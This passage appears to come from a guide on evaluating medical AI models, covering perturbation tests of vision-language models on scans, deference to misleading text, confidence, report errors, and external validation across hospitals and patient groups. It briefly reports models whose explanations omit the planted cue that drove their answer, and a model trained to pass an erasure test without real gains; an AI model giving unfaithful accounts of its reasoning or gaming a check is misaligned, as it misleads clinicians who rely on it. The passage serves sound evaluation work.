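Swapping one X-ray for another may also change the patient's build, the medical devices in view and any other diseases, and a model could pick up on any of these. To test a model's response to one finding, an evaluator has to remove that finding and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence and, separately, an equal area elsewhere in the image. A sound model should stop reporting the finding only when the marked region is covered. The three multimodal models that used the image changed between 18% and 34% of their correct answers when the marked region was covered, and between 10% and 15% when the other area was covered.

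A model's rate should be compared with the rate for radiologists, not with 100%. Even RAD-DINO, which uses only the image, changed just 6% of its correct answers. Of the two radiologists who took the same test, one changed 38% and the other 13%. Evidence of heart failure or pneumonia often extends beyond one rectangle, and when two radiologists checked 120 of the marked regions, one rated only 58 accurate and the other only 47.

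Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used a more exact method. Software filled in the lesion with plausible surrounding tissue. As a control, it filled in a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion intact. The images included colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and brain scans, and each came with a question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The main measure was the evidence sensitivity gap:

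gap = share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent"

Requests to refer the case to a specialist count as "absent". A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. A model that made no errors on perfectly edited images would have a gap of one.

Nine commercial models correctly reported the lesion in 83% to 89% of the original images. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of cases, with gaps of 0.27 to 0.47. This is one of the few such tests of current models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

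Specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they judged, and a trace of the lesion may have justified the models' answers in the other 16. But the models also reported the finding in 43% of the accepted erasures (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), compared with 9% to 31% of images that had never contained a lesion. Something around an erased lesion seems to prompt the answer, though the lesion-free colonoscopy images came from different parts of the bowel, which may also explain some of the difference.

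A model can also learn to pass this test. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in the same way, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But on unedited pairs of frames from the same patient's colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model they had started from. An evaluator should therefore include some unedited pairs, especially if the developer knows the test in advance.

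### Reordering the same evidence

Some changes to the input should have no effect on a model's diagnosis. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread there from elsewhere. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models had to choose between the two or answer "unsure".

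The researchers then reversed the order of the slices, and separately reversed the order in which the prompt named the two tumours. These are the shares of patients whose diagnosis changed, first on contrast-enhanced scans and then on T2 scans, a type of MRI on which the models were less accurate:

| Model | Slices reversed | Tumour names reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% / 14% | 6% / 11% |
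| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% / 21% | 7% / 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8% / 17% | 14% / 17% |
| MedGemma-27B | 24% / 49% | 59% / 68% |

Despite MedGemma's medical training, its diagnosis for most patients depended on which tumour the prompt named first. This problem is not apparent from its 64% accuracy on contrast-enhanced scans with the original prompt.

A hospital can easily run this test on its own scans because it doesn't need to know the diagnoses. A high rate of change is reason enough to stop. A low rate proves little about accuracy, because a model that answers "metastasis" for every scan would never change its answer.

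### Text that contradicts the image

An evaluator can measure how much a model defers to text by adding a false statement to a case that the model reads correctly from the image alone. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, using image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo had answered 348 of them correctly without any text. When the researchers added a wrong diagnosis suggested by a fictional colleague, accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's diagnosis in 68% of cases. When they instead added an invented patient history that pointed to another disease, accuracy fell to 7%.

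Part of the drop from 100% would have happened without the suggestion. The questions had five options, so some of the 348 were lucky guesses, and the model often switched between two answers when the researchers repeated a question. Replacing the suggestion with a harmless remark from the same colleague would show how large this effect is. But luck does not explain why the wrong answers so consistently matched the suggestion. The model is now old. *Nature Communications* published a larger version of the study, with eight models and 1,090 cases, in June 2026.

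Newer models have the same weakness. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a benchmark of 240 chest X-ray cases expanded into 2,522 versions. For each case, a radiologist confirmed the finding on the current X-ray and chose a different, plausible finding to use as misleading information. The benchmark then adds one item, either true or misleading, to the X-ray. The model must choose the finding in the current X-ray from a list of twelve.

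The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They counted how many answers that were correct from the image alone became wrong after the addition. The table gives the averages:

| Added item | Lost with the true version | Lost with the misleading version | Share of misleading losses that match the planted finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 31% | 46% | 64% |
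| Report on an earlier X-ray | 28% | 61% | 65% |
| Preliminary note on this X-ray | 13% | 78% | 85% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29% | 36% | 18% |
| Arrow drawn on the X-ray | 42% | 62% | 17% |

The column for the true version is the control, and its figures are surprisingly high. Adding accurate information made the models lose more than a quarter of their correct answers in most conditions. Some of these losses may be legitimate, since a genuine old report can mention other findings. Others must be of answers that were lucky guesses, because the models were poor at the basic task. GPT-5.5 identified 73 of the 240 findings (30%) from the image alone. A model that recognised 58 and guessed the other 182 at random would also get about 73.

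Subtracting the control gives a better estimate of the harm done by false information. The harm is about 65 points for the preliminary note, 33 for the earlier report and 14 for the reason for the scan. The models tended to adopt the planted finding when it came as text, but their errors were scattered over the list when the false cue was an image or an arrow.

False text had such a large effect partly because the benchmark required a single-letter answer and offered no option for saying that the note did not fit the X-ray. In a pilot with GPT-5.5, a prompt that warned the model about possible conflicts reduced the switching. An evaluator should use the hospital's actual prompt, allow free-text replies, and count how often the model points out the conflict.

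### When following the text is right

Doctors also rely on text. Lee and colleagues cite reviews and experiments in which clinical history affected radiologists' accuracy and confidence, and wrong or missing history could harm their reading. Buckley and colleagues mention a case in which several physicians overlooked an MRI abnormality because a written interpretation had missed it. In their own data, people answering the journal's image questions did no better when the questions contained more text, but they were anonymous respondents, not radiologists at work.

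Text helps models a great deal when it is right. GPT-4V Turbo scored 37% on the journal questions with the image alone and 63% with the text as well. In MC-CXR, a true report on an earlier X-ray raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 30.4% to 41.2%, while a misleading one lowered it to 15.4%. If *f* is the share of old reports that mislead, attaching them helps on average as long as:

41.2 × (1 − *f*) + 15.4 × *f* > 30.4

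The inequality holds whenever fewer than about 42% of the reports are misleading, which is true of almost every hospital. So a model that relies on its text can have excellent average accuracy. Its errors will then be concentrated in the patients whose records are wrong, who are too few to lower the average much.

The right response to a conflict between image and text also depends on the question. Suppose the history of the woman with chest pain puts her risk of aortic dissection at 40%, and that X-rays look clear in 40% of patients with a dissection and in 80% of similar patients without one. Of 100 such patients, 16 would have a clear X-ray and a dissection, and 48 would have a clear X-ray and no dissection, so her risk after a clear X-ray is 16 in 64, or 25%. A model that estimates her risk should let the history outweigh the image. But if the question is whether the X-ray shows a widened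 aorta, the answer is no, whatever the notes contain.

MC-CXR tests whether a model can identify what the image shows, so following the false text is a clear error. The journal questions require a diagnosis, and a detailed history of another disease is real evidence for that disease, so the fall to 7% is less serious than it looks. A colleague's passing suggestion deserves much less weight than a detailed history.

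The same objection applies to *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), which tested six open models on chest X-rays and eye scans. The experiment swapped either the image or the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. Swapping the text made the models perform far worse than random guessing, whereas swapping the image had little effect. But for the chest X-rays, the text was a radiologist's report, which is usually more reliable than these models' own reading, so it is reasonable for a model to follow it. A hospital should instead worry about a model that gives no sign that the report contradicts the image.

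### Wrong patients and out-of-date records

False context occurs in every hospital, when a scan or note ends up in the wrong patient's file or an old record describes a condition that has since cleared up.

MC-CXR includes a wrong-patient test, in which the misleading earlier X-rays come from other patients with similar demographics. The models lost 36% of their correct answers when shown these images, only seven percentage points more than when shown the patient's own earlier X-ray. The small difference may mean that the models make little use of earlier images, or that any second image confuses them. Lee and colleagues caution that the planted finding may be hard to recognise in some of the other patients' X-rays.

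When one patient's notes are paired with another patient's image, the main concern is whether the model reports the mismatch before attempting a diagnosis, rather than how accurate the diagnosis is. An evaluator can test this with obvious mismatches, such as a note recording the surgical removal of the left lung paired with an X-ray showing two lungs. A model is unsafe if it misses the contradiction and writes a fluent comparison of two different people. Software that compares patient identifiers before the model runs will catch most mix-ups more reliably, so the evaluator should also test that software with a few mismatched files.

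The best test cases for out-of-date records are patients whose earlier disease has resolved. The evaluator gives the model today's X-ray and the old report, including its date, and checks whether the old finding reappears in the answer. Repeating the test without the date is also useful, because staff often leave it out when they copy notes from one visit to the next. The woman's report from last year is a harder case. The slightly widened aorta it describes has probably not gone away, so the model should use the report as a reason to look for dissection without presenting last year's measurement as current.

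### Written reasoning

Vision-language models can explain their answers, and a doctor may take a good explanation as a sign that the answer is sound. To check whether the explanation reflects the real cause, an evaluator plants a cue that changes the answer, such as a remark that a previous doctor suspected pneumonia. If the model answers "pneumonia" only when the remark is present, the remark caused the answer, and an accurate explanation would mention it. The model fails the test if it leaves out the remark and describes a hazy patch in the lung instead.

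*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to chest X-rays, with cues planted in both the text and the image. The study scored six models' explanations on clinical correctness, on whether they credited what had actually driven the answer (attribution), and on whether they expressed an appropriate level of confidence. Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution and open models 1.4%, even though some open models gave final answers as accurate as those of the commercial models. Text cues shifted the explanations more than visual cues did. Even when a model acknowledged a planted cue, it was not necessarily basing its answer on the image.

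Four radiologists checked the scoring. Agreement with them (0 is none, 1 is perfect) was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for clinical correctness and only 0.09 for tone of confidence. The attribution result is therefore the most trustworthy, and it is the clearest reason not to accept a model's explanation as evidence of how it reached a diagnosis. An explanation can still expose a mistake, for example by placing the finding in the wrong lung.

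### Confidence that stays high

A confidence figure is useful if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, because staff can then review the doubtful cases. It should also fall when the evidence is removed. Lotfinia and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer and found that it averaged between 81% and 98% for wrong answers, depending on the model. Sending only answers below 80% for human review would have missed most of the errors of at least some of these models.

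A model's confidence also did not indicate whether it had used the marked evidence. Gemma-4-26B's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the finding was hidden and 99.7% for correct answers that did not change. The other models that used the image showed the same pattern, some with a larger gap.

The probabilities still carried some information in the models that used the image. For questions about the same finding, the probability of Yes had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 in those models and 0.50 in the text-only model. Confidence can therefore help flag errors only if the model uses the image, so an evaluator should run the swap test before relying on confidence.

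Conflicting inputs make models' confidence even less reliable. In Restrepo and colleagues' experiment, the models' calibration worsened after the text swap, and two models were most often wrong when they were most confident. This is almost inevitable if a model relies on a report that belongs to someone else. A confidence threshold therefore gives little protection against a misfiled record.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Khoramfar and colleagues removed every MRI slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, and told the models to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient. The models still named a tumour type in up to 76% of cases. A hospital can judge a model's caution better by how often it declines to answer such cases than by any confidence percentage it attaches to its answers.

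### Invented and omitted findings in reports

Many vision-language models write a whole radiology report instead of answering one question. Developers often score these reports by how many words they share with the radiologist's version, so a report with a dangerous mistake can still score well. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Lungs are clear. No effusion. No pneumothorax. Mediastinum is widened." and the model wrote the same report but with "normal" instead of "widened". Nine of the ten words match, but the model has left out the report's only sign of a possible aortic dissection.

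Models can drift into writing safe text for every patient. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *Measuring What VLMs Don’t Say*. The model repeats generic sentences and leaves out clinical terms, yet its word-overlap score stays high.

An evaluator should list the findings in each report and count invented findings separately from missed ones. If a model reports five findings, the reference standard confirms four of them, and the model misses two others, then it has invented one of its five findings and missed two of the six real ones. A single combined score would hide the difference between a model that raises false alarms and one that overlooks disease. The evaluator should also keep a separate count for findings that need immediate treatment.

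Hiding parts of the image helps to locate the cause of these errors. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tested eight report-writing models on chest X-rays with marked regions. The study looked for findings that stayed in the report after the evidence for them was covered, which means the model was generating them from learned patterns or other clues. It also looked for findings that disappeared when a neighbouring disease was covered, although their own region was still visible. A model with this fault might miss fluid around the lungs in a patient whose heart is normal, because it reports the fluid only when it also detects an enlarged heart.

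The frequency of such shortcuts varied considerably between models and between the two datasets. The models that scored highest on ordinary measures of report quality were not always those whose findings depended most on the right part of the image. A buyer comparing two report-writing products therefore needs both kinds of result.

### A test plan

The table lists the tests for a vision-language model. Most of them also work for a fusion model that outputs one probability, with a shift in that probability measured instead of a changed answer.

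| Failure | What the evaluator changes | Sound result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image not used | Swap in other patients' scans with the same and the opposite label | Answer reverses only with the opposite label | Answer never changes, or changes equally often after both swaps |
| Finding inferred from its surroundings | Erase the lesion; make the same edit elsewhere as a control | Finding disappears only when the lesion does | Model still reports the erased lesion |
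| Unstable reading | Reverse the order of slices or of answer options | Same diagnosis | Diagnosis changes, especially with the order of options |
| Deference to wrong text | Add a false note or colleague's suggestion; add a true one as a control | Model keeps its reading of the image and points out the conflict | Model adopts the planted diagnosis |
| Wrong-patient input | Attach another patient's scan or notes | Software or model flags the mismatch | Fluent comparison of two different people |
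| Out-of-date input | Attach an old report of a disease that has cleared, with and without its date | Model describes today's image | Old finding reappears as current |
| Misleading explanation | Plant a cue that changes the answer | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation cites only image features |
| False confidence | Remove the decisive evidence; compare confidence in right and wrong answers | Confidence falls, or the model declines to answer | Wrong answers as confident as right ones |
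| Invented finding | Use normal scans, and scans with the finding covered | Report leaves the finding out | Finding stays in the report |
| Omitted finding | Use scans with rare or urgent findings; cover neighbouring diseases | Report still includes the finding | Nearly identical text for every patient |

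## Testing the model in other hospitals and patient groups

A model can do well in every test at the hospital where developers trained it and still fail at another nearby. External validation is meant to catch this, but most of the papers that Schouten and colleagues reviewed did not include it. Accuracy usually falls in external validation, but the size of the fall is hard to predict. Reported losses in AUROC include 0.03 and 0.19.

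### Why accuracy falls, input by input

If the woman with chest pain had gone to a different hospital, which had bought a model trained at the first, nearly every input to the model would have differed slightly from the data it was trained on.

Another hospital's X-rays may come from a different manufacturer's machine, whose software sharpens edges and sets contrast differently. Staff also often X-ray very ill patients lying in bed, which makes the middle of the chest look wider. A wide middle is also the main X-ray sign of aortic dissection, so a model trained on standing patients could raise many false alarms in a department that X-rays most people lying down.

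ECG files differ between hospitals, although ECGs look more standardised. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) applied a model trained at Columbia University's hospital in New York to records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They had to reorder the leads and cut the sampling rate from 500 to 250 measurements per second. Without the change in sampling rate, every heart would have seemed to beat at half its real speed. The Boston files also lacked atrial rate, one of the model's seven numerical inputs, so the researchers entered zero for everyone, as the model's instructions specify for missing values.

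Laboratory values carry a similar risk. Some hospitals measure troponin T and others troponin I, and the two scales are not interchangeable. D-dimer, a clotting test, is reported in two units that differ by a factor of about two. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (Eggleton, Ryan and Gallego, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which a D-dimer below 500 ng/mL, together with a clinical risk score of zero, ruled out dissection with 99.9% sensitivity. A result of 400 in the unit that gives lower numbers corresponds to about 800 in the other, so a model trained on the other unit would wrongly treat 400 as reassuring. Developers can avoid some of this by recording each result only as positive or negative by the laboratory's own cut-off, as Kolossváry's group did for their chest-pain model, but the model then can't distinguish a barely raised troponin from a very high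 one.

Doctors' habits in ordering tests also differ, so a model that relies on whether a test was ordered loses that clue at a hospital that orders it for every patient.

Written reports vary in style as well as language. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's language model Qwen3 to look for mistakes in Chinese radiology reports. It misclassified 0.5% of chest reports and 2.2% of spine reports. The researchers attribute the higher error rate for spine reports to their complicated descriptions of wear and many synonyms, such as "osteophyte" and "spur". A model trained on reports with a fixed template could have similar problems at a hospital whose radiologists write freely.

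The last cause is case mix, the range of patients a hospital sees. A diagnostic model learns to separate people with the disease from the other patients in its training set. Eggleton and colleagues describe an ECG model for dissection that treated ST elevation, the classic sign of a major heart attack, as evidence against dissection. This works well where heart attacks are the main alternative diagnosis, but it does little to separate dissection from strained muscle. It is also dangerous for the minority of patients whose dissection blocks a coronary artery, because their ECG can look exactly like that of a heart attack.

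### Models that recognise the hospital

A network trained on X-rays from several hospitals can learn to tell the hospitals apart and use that as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In the best-known demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network could identify the source of an X-ray almost every time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against about 1% of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital helped a lot in predicting the label. A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, but about 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

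A model can appear to detect pneumonia when it is only identifying the hospital. Suppose 340 of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10 of 1,000 from another. A model gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low score. Across the combined set, it ranks the ill patient above the healthy one in 58% of pairs and ties in 41%, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Within either hospital, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

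An evaluator should therefore ask for the AUROC within each hospital, not just the pooled figure. The same check works for equipment. Patients too ill to travel to the X-ray room are X-rayed with a portable machine, so a model can learn to associate portable images with sickness. If its accuracy drops sharply when it is tested only on portable images, it was probably relying partly on the type of machine.

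### Validation designs

Four designs are common, and they support different claims:

| Design | What a good result supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same hospital | The model copes with new patients and small changes in practice | It may depend on that hospital's machines and habits |
| Leave-one-hospital-out | The training method produces models that work at hospitals like these | Nobody has tested the final model, trained on all of them, anywhere new |
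| Independent hospital, same research team | This exact model works at that hospital | The team chose the hospital, the exclusions and what to publish |
| Independent hospital, outside evaluators | The model works in other people's hands | It may still fail at the next hospital |

In leave-one-hospital-out testing with five hospitals, developers train a model on data from four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each has been the test hospital once. This yields five scores from five slightly different models. An ordinary random split is a much weaker test because every hospital appears in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by relying on features specific to those hospitals. Leave-one-hospital-out testing loses its value if developers keep adjusting the model until the five scores look good. They then need a sixth hospital for an independent test.

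The word "external" covers several of these designs, so readers have to check who the test patients were. Eggleton and colleagues found seven studies of deep learning for the early diagnosis of dissection. Two tested their models at a different hospital. A third, from Taiwan, used separate groups of patients from its own institution, but the review lists one of its results as external. The other four tested only on internal data. One of the two models tested elsewhere, a South Korean X-ray model, had an AUROC of 0.955 at the outside hospital. Its developers published no AUROC for the original hospital, so any drop in performance is unknown. Its reported sensitivity, specificity and predictive value also imply that about a quarter of the test patients had a dissection, compared with about 1 in 980 emergency patients with chest pain.

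Outside evaluators are most valuable when the developer sells the product. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offered an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of hospitals had adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the alert at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the alert missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis can explain part of such a gap. Billing codes, clinical criteria and doctors' judgement each identify a different group of patients as having sepsis, as Patil, Jha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*.

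### A chest-pain model at two Boston hospitals

The largest loss on record here belongs to the X-ray model from Massachusetts General Hospital that Kolossváry and colleagues built for patients with chest pain. They tested it at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which is also a large teaching hospital in Boston. Eggleton and colleagues give these results, with the threshold set to catch 99% of ill patients each time:

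| Test | AUROC | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 0.86 | 17.3% |
| Brigham, model unchanged | 0.67 | 6.8% |
| Brigham, after retraining on local data | 0.74 | 10.4% |

The review lists the model under aortic dissection, but according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Deep Learning Assessment of X-Rays Improve Triage of Patients*, the model estimated the 30-day risk of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one), a clot in the lung, dissection or death. Its results at Massachusetts General confirm this. The model flagged most patients there, and 22% of those it flagged had one of these outcomes, which is possible only if about 19% of all the test patients did. Dissection alone would have affected about 0.1%.

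So the fall from 0.86 to 0.67 is not a measure of how well the model finds dissections. The results for individual conditions are available only after the local retraining:

| Condition | Age, sex and blood results | With the X-ray model added |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Clot in the lung | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Death from any cause | 0.68 | 0.83 |

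The X-ray helped most with dissection and death and added nothing for coronary syndrome, which troponin already detects. A hospital that mainly wants to find heart attacks would gain nothing from this model, even with local data.

Nobody has established why the network lost so much accuracy between two hospitals in the same city. The researchers acknowledge that their records lacked the patients' main symptoms and triage information, so it is hard to tell whether the Brigham saw different patients or the network had learnt something peculiar to Massachusetts General's images.

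Although it was published in 2023, this model is also the only one of the seven in Eggleton and colleagues' review that combined images with blood results and was tested at a different hospital. Patil and colleagues, who reviewed work published up to the end of 2024, describe large external tests of models that combine imaging, laboratory data and records as limited. Most of the recent multi-hospital evidence comes from ECG and text models, which are a useful but incomplete guide to models that combine imaging with other data.

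### An outside test of a released ECG model

Otabor and colleagues' study is a good example of how to run an outside test. They examined EchoNext-Mini, which uses the ECG trace, age, sex and a few measurements to detect structural heart disease. This term covers faults of the valves, heart muscle or surrounding tissue that normally take an ultrasound scan to find. The model's developers had published both the trained model and their test data.

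The evaluators first ran the model on the developers' own test set and got the published AUROC exactly for ten of its twelve outputs. That step matters because it rules out a mistake in their software as the explanation for any later loss. They then ran it on 45,878 Boston patients who had an ultrasound within a year of their ECG. These are some of the results:

| AUROC | Developers' test set | Boston |
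|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping of the left ventricle | 0.852 | 0.835 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Leaking mitral valve | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Leaking pulmonary valve | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| Thickened heart wall | 0.734 | 0.679 |
| Any of the eleven conditions | 0.820 | 0.790 |

The headline loss is 0.03, but losses for individual conditions range from zero to 0.11. The largest, for a badly leaking pulmonary valve, is less certain than it looks because only about 0.4% of the developers' 5,442 test ECGs, or roughly 22 recordings, came from patients with that condition. The loss for a narrowed aortic valve is based on many more patients and is the main concern.

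Much of the evaluators' work went into establishing the reference standard. The two hospitals recorded ultrasound results in different forms, and the Boston form often left fields blank. The developers had counted a blank as "no disease", which was safe in New York because staff there almost always filled in the fields. In Boston, staff graded the severity of aortic valve narrowing in only 11.5% of scans, so the evaluators used blood-flow measurements to fill most of the gaps. They could not do this for leaking aortic valves, where the AUROC was 0.730 when they counted blanks as healthy and 0.634 when they excluded those patients. The true value is probably between the two, so reporting either number alone would have given a false impression of precision.

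### How different the second hospital was

Testing a model at another hospital is more demanding the more that hospital differs from the first. Wang and colleagues' report checker had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on 95,582 reports from its first hospital and 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.95) on 44,839 from a second. The drop was small, but the second hospital was an easy test because it was similar to the first. Both belong to Kunming Medical University and write reports in Chinese, and the same two radiologists decided which reports from each contained a mistake. The study also left out emergency reports. The underlying model, Qwen3, was not trained on the first hospital's reports, so it had little opportunity to learn that hospital's reporting habits, although the researchers did choose it from five models based on its results there.

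Plain accuracy would have hidden this loss. It rounded to 0.99 at the first hospital and 1.00 at the second, because the vast majority of reports contain no mistake and are easy to classify correctly. Balanced accuracy keeps those reports from dominating the score. The result also doesn't show how well the model reads images, because the model was given only text and could not have detected a tumour that the radiologist had overlooked.

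*TARGET-AI* involved a much bigger change of setting. It uses two models to reduce the false alarms that result from running an ECG model on everyone. The first, trained on 118 million coded events from the health records of 159,322 people, picks out patients at high risk of structural heart disease. The second, trained on 754,533 pairs of ECGs and heart ultrasounds, reads those patients' ECGs.

The developers tested the system on 5,198 later patients referred for their first ultrasound and on 33,518 participants in UK Biobank, a research study of British volunteers. Compared with screening everyone, selecting patients first removed a median of 87.8% of false alarms across conditions in the later patients and 61.7% in UK Biobank, so the share remaining was about three times as high in UK Biobank. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms even if they are chosen at random, so the reduction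 is impressive only because sensitivity held up in UK Biobank.

The two groups differed in many ways. The volunteers were not referred patients, and their reference standard was a heart MRI instead of an ultrasound. The smaller benefit is therefore unsurprising, but it can't be attributed to any one difference. The benefit in another hospital would probably differ from both results, because its conditions would match neither the volunteer study nor the developers' own clinic.

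### Small tests and the spread between hospitals

Many external tests are too small to detect a drop in performance. If a model finds 45 of 50 ill patients at a new hospital, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it found 450 of 500, the interval would run from about 87% to 92%.

The problem gets worse when evaluators compare hospitals. Suppose the model found 450 of 500 ill patients at its home hospital and 41 of 50 at a new one, a drop from 90% to 82%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point gain to a 19-point drop. Reporting "no significant difference" would be correct but useless, because the interval includes a large drop. Evaluators should state in advance the largest drop they could accept, then recruit enough ill patients to rule it out.

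When there are several hospitals, a single average is not enough either. Suppose five large ones give AUROCs of 0.86, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.75. The average is 0.82, and the interval around that average runs from 0.77 to 0.87. A sixth hospital wants to know its own likely result, which varies much more than the average does:

range for a new hospital = average ± 2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the five results, 0.042, and 2.78 is the multiplier for a 95% range from five values. The resulting prediction interval, 0.69 to 0.95, assumes that the sixth hospital resembles the other five. If the hospitals are small, part of the spread is due to chance, which a random-effects meta-analysis can separate from real differences between hospitals.

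A useful report includes the number of ill patients, the result and its interval for every hospital, followed by the average and the prediction interval. It also discusses the hospital with the worst result. In this example, the hospital at 0.75 is the most informative of the five because other hospitals may differ in the same way.

How much a model's performance appears to drop can also depend on the measure used. In *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage*, researchers in India tested an ECG model on patients in another part of the country. The AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, fell from 0.66 to 0.50. That area also falls when the disease is rarer, so the model may have ranked patients nearly as well as before while its positive results became less reliable.

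### Sex, age, ethnicity and device

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the model works badly. Otabor and colleagues divided their Boston patients in several ways:

| Group | Patients | Share with the disease | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,309 | 43% | 0.801 |
| Men | 23,569 | 51% | 0.778 |
| Under 65 | 19,492 | 32% | 0.773 |
| 65 to 79 | 15,360 | 51% | 0.751 |
| 80 and over | 11,026 | 70% | 0.732 |
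| White | 31,775 | 48% | 0.786 |
| Black | 6,053 | 48% | 0.802 |
| Hispanic | 2,116 | 38% | 0.778 |
| Asian | 1,486 | 38% | 0.806 |

The AUROC for all patients is 0.790, higher than in any of the three age groups, because older people have more heart disease and the model can use each patient's age. When the test mixes ages, many pairs consist of an ill 85-year-old and a healthy 40-year-old, which age alone can usually rank correctly. Within one age group, the model has to rely on the ECG. The same effect makes a model look better at a hospital with patients of all ages than at a clinic for the elderly, even if it reads every ECG equally well in both.

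The differences between ethnic groups are small. The widest, between Asian and Hispanic patients, is 0.028, with an interval from just below zero to about 0.06. This is encouraging, especially because 30% of the developers' patients were Hispanic and 29% white, while 69% of the Boston patients were white. But the ethnicity data came from administrative records, which lacked it for 2,742 patients. Testing ECG models on multi-ethnic groups is still the exception, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*.

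A model can have the same AUROC for two groups and still miss more ill patients in one of them, because the hospital applies one threshold to everybody. Women tend to have lower troponin values than men, so a model might give slightly lower scores to women, whether ill or healthy. Suppose the scores form bell curves and women's lie half a standard deviation below men's. The AUROC is then identical for both sexes, but a threshold that catches 90% of ill men catches only 78% of ill women. Evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity at the actual threshold for each group, along with the number of ill patients in it. For a group with five ill patients, the table should give only the count, because five are too few to support a conclusion.

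Results also need to be broken down by device. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports results for ECGs from two suppliers' systems, GE Healthcare's MUSE and Baxter's EPIPHANY. For X-rays and scans, results would be grouped by manufacturer, portable or fixed machine, and scanning protocol. Hospitals often use particular machines for particular patients, so a difference between devices may reflect how ill the patients were. The cleanest test is to record the same patients on both machines, which is easy for ECGs but hard to justify for CT scans because of the radiation.

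Accuracy often declines when a model moves from specialist centres to community patients, according to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*. EchoNext-Mini did slightly better in outpatients (0.796) than in inpatients and intensive care patients (0.773), but all of them had been referred for an ultrasound. None of these results covers people whose doctors saw no need for a heart scan.

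### Whether local retraining repairs the model

The usual response to a loss in AUROC is to retrain the model on some of the new hospital's patients, starting from what it has already learnt. At the Brigham, this recovered 0.07 of the 0.19 that the chest-pain model had lost, leaving it 0.12 below its original AUROC. Adjusting the probabilities or moving the threshold would not have recovered any of the loss, because neither changes AUROC.

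Retraining can also hide a fault that has a simpler fix. If the new laboratory reports troponin in different units, converting the units solves the problem for every patient. Retraining would compensate only roughly, and the retrained model would make errors once somebody corrected the units. Before retraining, an evaluator should check the units, lead order, image processing, blank fields and the time at which each value becomes available.

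The model may also learn the new hospital's shortcuts, including local doctors' suspicions as reflected in the tests they order, and this is harder to notice. To check for it, the evaluator can again train a model only on which tests were ordered, this time using the local data.

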